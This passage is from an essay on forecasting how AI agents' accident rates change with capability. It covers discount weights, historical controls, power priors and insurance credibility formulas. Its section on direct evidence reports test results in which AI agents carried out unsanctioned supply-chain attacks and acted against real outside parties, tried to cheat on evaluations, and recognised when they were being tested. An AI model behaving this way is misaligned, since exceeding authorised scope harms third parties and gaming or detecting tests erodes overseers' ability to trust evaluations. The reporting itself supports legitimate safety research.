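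A test is a *gate* if failing it rules out some use of the human record, no matter how many hours the record covers. Other tests only lower the record's *discount weight*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much each human observation counts in the forecast. The choice between a gate and a lower weight depends on whether the forecaster knows in which direction the human record is wrong.

If experts have a quarter as many accidents as novices, a forecaster could apply this slope to agents, with a discount weight of *a*, by multiplying the old agent's accident rate by (1/4)^*a*.

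| Discount weight | Forecast for the more capable agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 times the old rate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.87 times |
| 0 | No change |

If the more capable agent chooses riskier methods and has twice as many accidents, the right multiplier is 2. No weight between 0 and 1 gives a multiplier above 1, so discounting the human slope can reduce the error but can't produce a forecast of more accidents. The best weight in that range is 0, which leaves the slope out.

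A discount is suitable when the record could be wrong in either direction. For example, an incomplete log of administrators' mistakes from a single company might come from an unusually careful team or an unusually careless one. The forecaster has no reason to expect an error in one particular direction, so she can still use the log but give it less weight.

Many of the tests of agents will come back "unknown". Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that agents have the crucial link, and that their accident rate will fall to a quarter if they have it and double if they don't. The average of the two multipliers is about 1.1, which suggests almost no change, even though she considers that unlikely. She should report both multipliers and her probability for each.

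### Pocock's conditions for borrowing old patients

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial compares patients on a new treatment with *controls*, who get the standard one. Recruiting controls is expensive, so researchers sometimes want to reuse those from an earlier trial. Stuart Pocock's *The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials* (1976) gives six conditions that the earlier controls should meet. This table applies those conditions to two records that someone might reuse for a new version of an AI agent.

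| Condition for the earlier controls | Pilots' record | Record of the agent's previous version |
|---|---|---|
| They had the same precisely defined standard treatment | Fail: pilots do a different job | Pass if tasks and permissions are unchanged |
| They came from a recent trial with the same entry requirements | Fail: examiners license pilots, while developers release agents | Pass if the release tests are the same |
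| Researchers evaluated the results in the same way | Fail: aviation has its own official definition of an accident | Pass if developers define and log accidents as before |
| Important characteristics were similarly distributed | Fail | Pass if the users and the difficulty of their tasks are similar |
| The trial took place in the same organisation, with largely the same investigators | Fail | Pass |
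| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | Fail | Doubtful, because retraining may have changed the agent's habits |

Pilots fail all six of Pocock's criteria. These criteria are the right standard for anyone who wants to add pilots' accidents to agents' accidents and divide by the total exposure, though they are harsh for such different performers because Pocock was writing about two groups of patients with the same illness. Someone who only wants a mechanism to look for in agents can ignore most of them.

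Even when old controls met the conditions, Pocock assumed that their true results differed from those of new controls by some unknown bias, equally likely to be in either direction. He asked researchers to specify how large this bias might be. The larger it might be, the more his method discounts the old controls. This discount relies on the bias having no known direction.

The possible bias also limits how much a huge record can improve the forecast. If pilots' accident rate could differ from agents' by a factor of three in either direction, even a record of a billion flying hours would leave the agents' rate uncertain by that factor.

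### Working out a rate

Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described a more explicit discount, the *power prior*, in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000). The *likelihood* of the old data is how probable those data would be for each possible value of the unknown rate. The power prior raises this likelihood to a power *a* between 0 and 1, so the old data count in full when *a* is 1 and not at all when *a* is 0.

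For accidents the mathematics is short. Say humans had *y0* accidents in *e0* hours and agents had *y* accidents in *e* hours. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate λ, the combined likelihood is proportional to

[λ^*y0* × exp(−λ*e0*)]^*a* × λ^*y* × exp(−λ*e*) = λ^(*a* × *y0* + *y*) × exp[−λ(*a* × *e0* + *e*)]

The rate that makes this largest is

estimated rate = (*a* × *y0* + *y*) ÷ (*a* × *e0* + *e*)

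Each human accident and each human hour counts as a fraction *a* of one. In an invented example, human administrators had 20 accidents in 1,000,000 hours, and agents doing the same job had 3 in 10,000 hours.

| Discount weight *a* | Human hours counted | Estimated accidents per 100,000 agent hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 27 |
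| 0 | 0 | 30 |

The choice of weight changes the forecast 13-fold, although every row uses the same data. A forecaster who publishes only "2.3 per 100,000 hours" leaves out the assumption that largely determined that figure. She should also state the weight and show how the forecast changes with it.

Weights can also be misleading on their own. In this example, a weight of 0.01 gives the two records equal influence, even though it looks small, because the humans worked a hundred times as long. If the humans had worked 100 million hours at the same accident rate, the same weight would count a million of those hours and bring the estimate back down to 2.3. Reporting the number of human hours counted is clearer.

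The agents' own record can rule out some weights. If agents had accidents at the human rate, we would expect 0.2 in 10,000 hours, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 900. The agents had three, so full pooling is hard to defend here. Those three accidents alone give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 88 per 100,000 hours, and the estimates for weights of 1 and 0.1 are both below it.

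Human data are more useful when the agents' record is short and clean. If the agents had no accidents in their 10,000 hours, giving the human data a weight of 0 would produce an estimated accident rate of zero, which nobody should believe. A weight of 0.01 would produce an estimate of 1 per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, the clean record alone is compatible with any rate up to about 30 per 100,000 hours. The human record would therefore largely determine the estimate, and the forecaster would need a good reason to think it relevant.

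In the original example, the estimate is always between the human rate of 2 and the agents' recorded rate of 30, but the true rate might be outside that range. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, explains that engineers distinguish *evident* failures, which operators notice in normal work, from *hidden* ones. A flat tyre is evident if the car is driving on it, but hidden if it is the spare in the boot. If half of the agents' accidents were hidden, their true rate would be about 60, and no choice of weight would produce an estimate that high.

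### How insurers choose the weight

Insurers often have to set a price for a client whose own record is too short to rely on. They use a *credibility* weight, *Z*:

*Z* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *K*)

estimate = *Z* × client's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate of the group

Here *w* is the client's exposure, and *K* is the typical random variation within one client's record divided by the variation between clients' true rates. *K* is small when clients' true rates differ a lot, so each client's own record soon dominates, and large when clients are similar and their records differ mainly by luck.

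This is the formula from the agent example in another form, with *K* = *a* × *e0*. When *a* is 0.01, *K* and *w* are both 10,000 hours, so *Z* is one half and the estimate is halfway between 2 and 30. An insurer can calculate *K* from the records of many clients, but someone comparing one profession with one kind of agent has only one pair of rates and has to guess *K*.

Doyeon Jang used credibility to price liability insurance for driverless cars in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The data cover 648 reported Waymo crashes over roughly 116 million miles in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026. The rates here are per million miles.

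| City | Million miles | Own crash rate | *Z* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's own rate was the highest, but it had so few miles that the formula moved its estimate most of the way to the overall rate of 5.59. The weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, which is how much driving a city would need before its own record counted for half of its estimate. Pilots and AI agents differ far more than one company's cars do between Phoenix and Austin, so the variation between their true rates is probably larger. That would make *K* smaller and strengthen the case for relying on the agents' own record.

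The standard formula draws equally on data from every city. Jang wanted an insurer entering Boston to draw more on data from cities like Boston, so he trained a small neural network to measure similarity. The network used maps, census figures and crash records for 5,239 areas, each about 460 metres across, and learned to score areas as similar if human drivers had similar claim rates there. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston's similarity to San Francisco was 0.87, and Austin's similarity to Phoenix was 0.91.

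He then tested several methods by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. The scores are log-likelihoods, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| One crash rate for every city | −133.2 |
| Partial pooling, with all cities equally similar | −28.2 |
| Partial pooling, with learned similarity | −30.2 |

Partial pooling, which moves each city's estimate only part of the way towards the others, was far better than assuming a single rate. Using learned similarity gave no further improvement, and the ranking of the partial-pooling methods changed when Jang repeated the calculation. He then simulated cities in which the learned similarity was correct. Even then, the test needed about twelve cities for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage over a simpler measure of similarity. The simulation shows how much data the test needs,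 but not whether the learned similarity is right for real cities.

His forecasts for new cities were also very uncertain. For Boston, the middle estimate was 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.28. That estimate is lower than the rate in any of the four cities with data, probably because the model attributed much of the observed crash rate to the software version that did most of the driving, and the Boston forecast did not assume that version.

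Jang had data on hundreds of crashes from four cities, with the same company and the same kind of car, and still could not tell whether his measure of similarity improved the forecasts. A forecaster who decides that pilots are "0.3 similar" to AI agents is in a much weaker position. To check the 0.3, someone would need accident rates for both people and agents in perhaps a dozen occupations, to see whether the pairs that scored as similar also had similar rates.

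### Direct evidence about agents

Researchers can also estimate the slope from agents themselves, by comparing models of different capability. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI gave OpenAI's models a cybersecurity exercise and checked whether they attacked targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated everything the agents did, so the agents couldn't harm anyone. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block such activity.

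Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. GPT-5.5, the oldest of the three models tested, never completed an unsanctioned attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra, the newest, in 29.2%. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope.

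Astra is also the more capable model. In another AISI test, agents tried to gain control of a simulated company network with no human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol in none.

On this evidence, the agents' slope goes the opposite way from the pilots'. Astra's rate was 4.6 times Sol's, while Knecht's less qualified pilots had about 3.7 times as many serious accidents per hour as the more qualified ones. Because the two ratios run in opposite directions, averaging them geometrically would give a forecast of almost no change, which neither dataset supports.

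Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a third from the same developer adds little evidence. If capability had no effect and the three rates differed only by chance, they would still rise in order of capability one time in six. The models also differ in many ways besides capability, including how OpenAI trained them to respect limits.

Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the results would have been about the same, 6.3% and 29.2%. These attempt and success rates are invented. Completed attacks are the right measure for estimating harm, but finding out whether capable agents are more reckless requires counting attempts.

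AISI counted attempts in an earlier study of cheating, which it defined as using a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures:

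| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum rates, because AISI used a language model to find the cheating and it may have missed some. AISI concluded that the details of training affect cheating substantially. The rate fell and then rose across OpenAI's three models, and both Anthropic models had lower rates than all three.

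OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite of the September result. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to do things like lose data or make unauthorised transactions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post from the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI has an interest in good results for its new model, but both sets of results may be correct, since they come from different tasks under different conditions.

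Test results from a newer model don't resolve the question either. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to gain control of AISI's simulated network, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models behaved similarly on most alignment tests. But the newer model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a worse guide to how it behaves elsewhere. AISI gave the same problem as the main limitation of its September results.

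In July 2026, some agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of these runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

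Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but the nine were not independent. Most of the activity came from a sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used material it had left behind. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI cautioned that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

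In all these tests the agents acted deliberately, so the results aren't accident rates. They are relevant to the incentive test because they show that capable agents sometimes exceed their limits when a task is hard and a forbidden method would help. That is enough to reject the claim that a more capable agent will always stay within its limits. To estimate how accidents change with capability, researchers would have to run many models from several developers on the same ordinary tasks and count attempts and completed harms separately.

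### Whether scoring only dresses up intuition

A sceptic could object that nobody knows the right discount weight, so a forecaster will choose one that gives the answer she already believed. Readers will then trust her intuition more than they would a plain opinion, because she has stated it as a number with two significant figures. In the example above, she could get any answer between 2.3 and 30 by changing the weight.

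The objection is right about the weight. Engineers who estimate the risk of an explosion usually have years of failure data and detailed causal models, as MIRI points out. AI developers mostly have benchmarks, and no formula can make up for the missing data and models.

Most of the procedure doesn't depend on the weight, though. Someone who dislikes the conclusion can check whether the human record includes exposure, whether agents choose their own methods, or whether three accidents are compatible with the human rate. If a gate fails, it does so regardless of the forecaster's temperament. People who rely on an overall impression can keep it after one of their reasons turns out to be wrong, because they never stated those reasons.

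Stating the weight also shows which disagreements matter. Risk assessors often round probabilities to the nearest power of ten. In the worked example, this turns every estimate with a weight of 0.1 or less into about one accident in 10,000 hours, and only full pooling gives one in 100,000. People who disagree about whether the weight should be 0.1 or 0.001 therefore don't have to settle the question unless they need a more exact answer. Rounding also removes some of the false precision that the sceptic complained about.

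The reply works only if the forecaster chooses her range of weights before she calculates the results, much as Green and Armstrong had an administrator apply a fixed rule to experts' ratings. If she adjusts the weight until the answer looks sensible, the sceptic's objection applies to her. Even if she chooses the range in advance, she can't claim that the procedure makes her more accurate until someone has compared such forecasts with what happened.

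### The forecast that the pilot argument supports

The argument was that more qualified pilots crash less per hour, so more capable agents will cause fewer accidents per task.

| Test | Result | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Several links between experience and safety are unknown in agents | A reason to test for those links, not to expect a fourfold fall |
| Exposure | Pass for pilots, using estimated hours; the argument then switches from hours to tasks | The size of the fall doesn't carry over |
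| Selection | Unresolved: careful pilots may be more likely to seek the extra rating | The fall may not come from skill |
| Severity | Severe accidents involving agents may have causes that no pilot faces | No estimate for catastrophes |
| Incentives | Pass where rules fix the method; fail where agents choose it and training doesn't penalise harm enough | No direction for agents that choose their own methods |
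| Feedback | Pass for frequent, obvious mistakes; fail for rare harms whose near misses look like successes | Covers only familiar accidents |
| Independence | Fail for copies of one model | Covers only the average rate |
| Direct evidence | Mixed, and mostly from cybersecurity tests | No reliable slope to replace the pilots' |

Neither the level nor the slope survives. What remains is a mechanism, that skill prevents blunders when the performer can't use it to take on more risk. The forecast it supports is this:

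*If two versions of an agent do the same tasks with the same fixed procedure and permissions, the more capable version will probably have fewer accidents per task of the familiar, frequent kind. Pilots' records don't show how many fewer. If the agents choose their own methods, pilots' records don't show whether accidents will rise or fall. They provide no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe or of many agents failing together.*

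A forecaster should replace "probably" with a number, such as 75%, so that people can check the forecast later. She should say that the number is her own judgement, because it can't be calculated from the pilots' data. She should also state which agent versions the forecast covers, and withdraw it when the developer replaces those versions.

Developers could test the first part fairly easily. If the old version has an accident in 1% of tasks and the new one in 0.25%, they would need about 1,700 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new version only halves the 1% rate, they would need about 4,700 per version. If the old version has an accident once in 100,000 tasks, detecting a halved rate would take about 4.7 million tasks per version.
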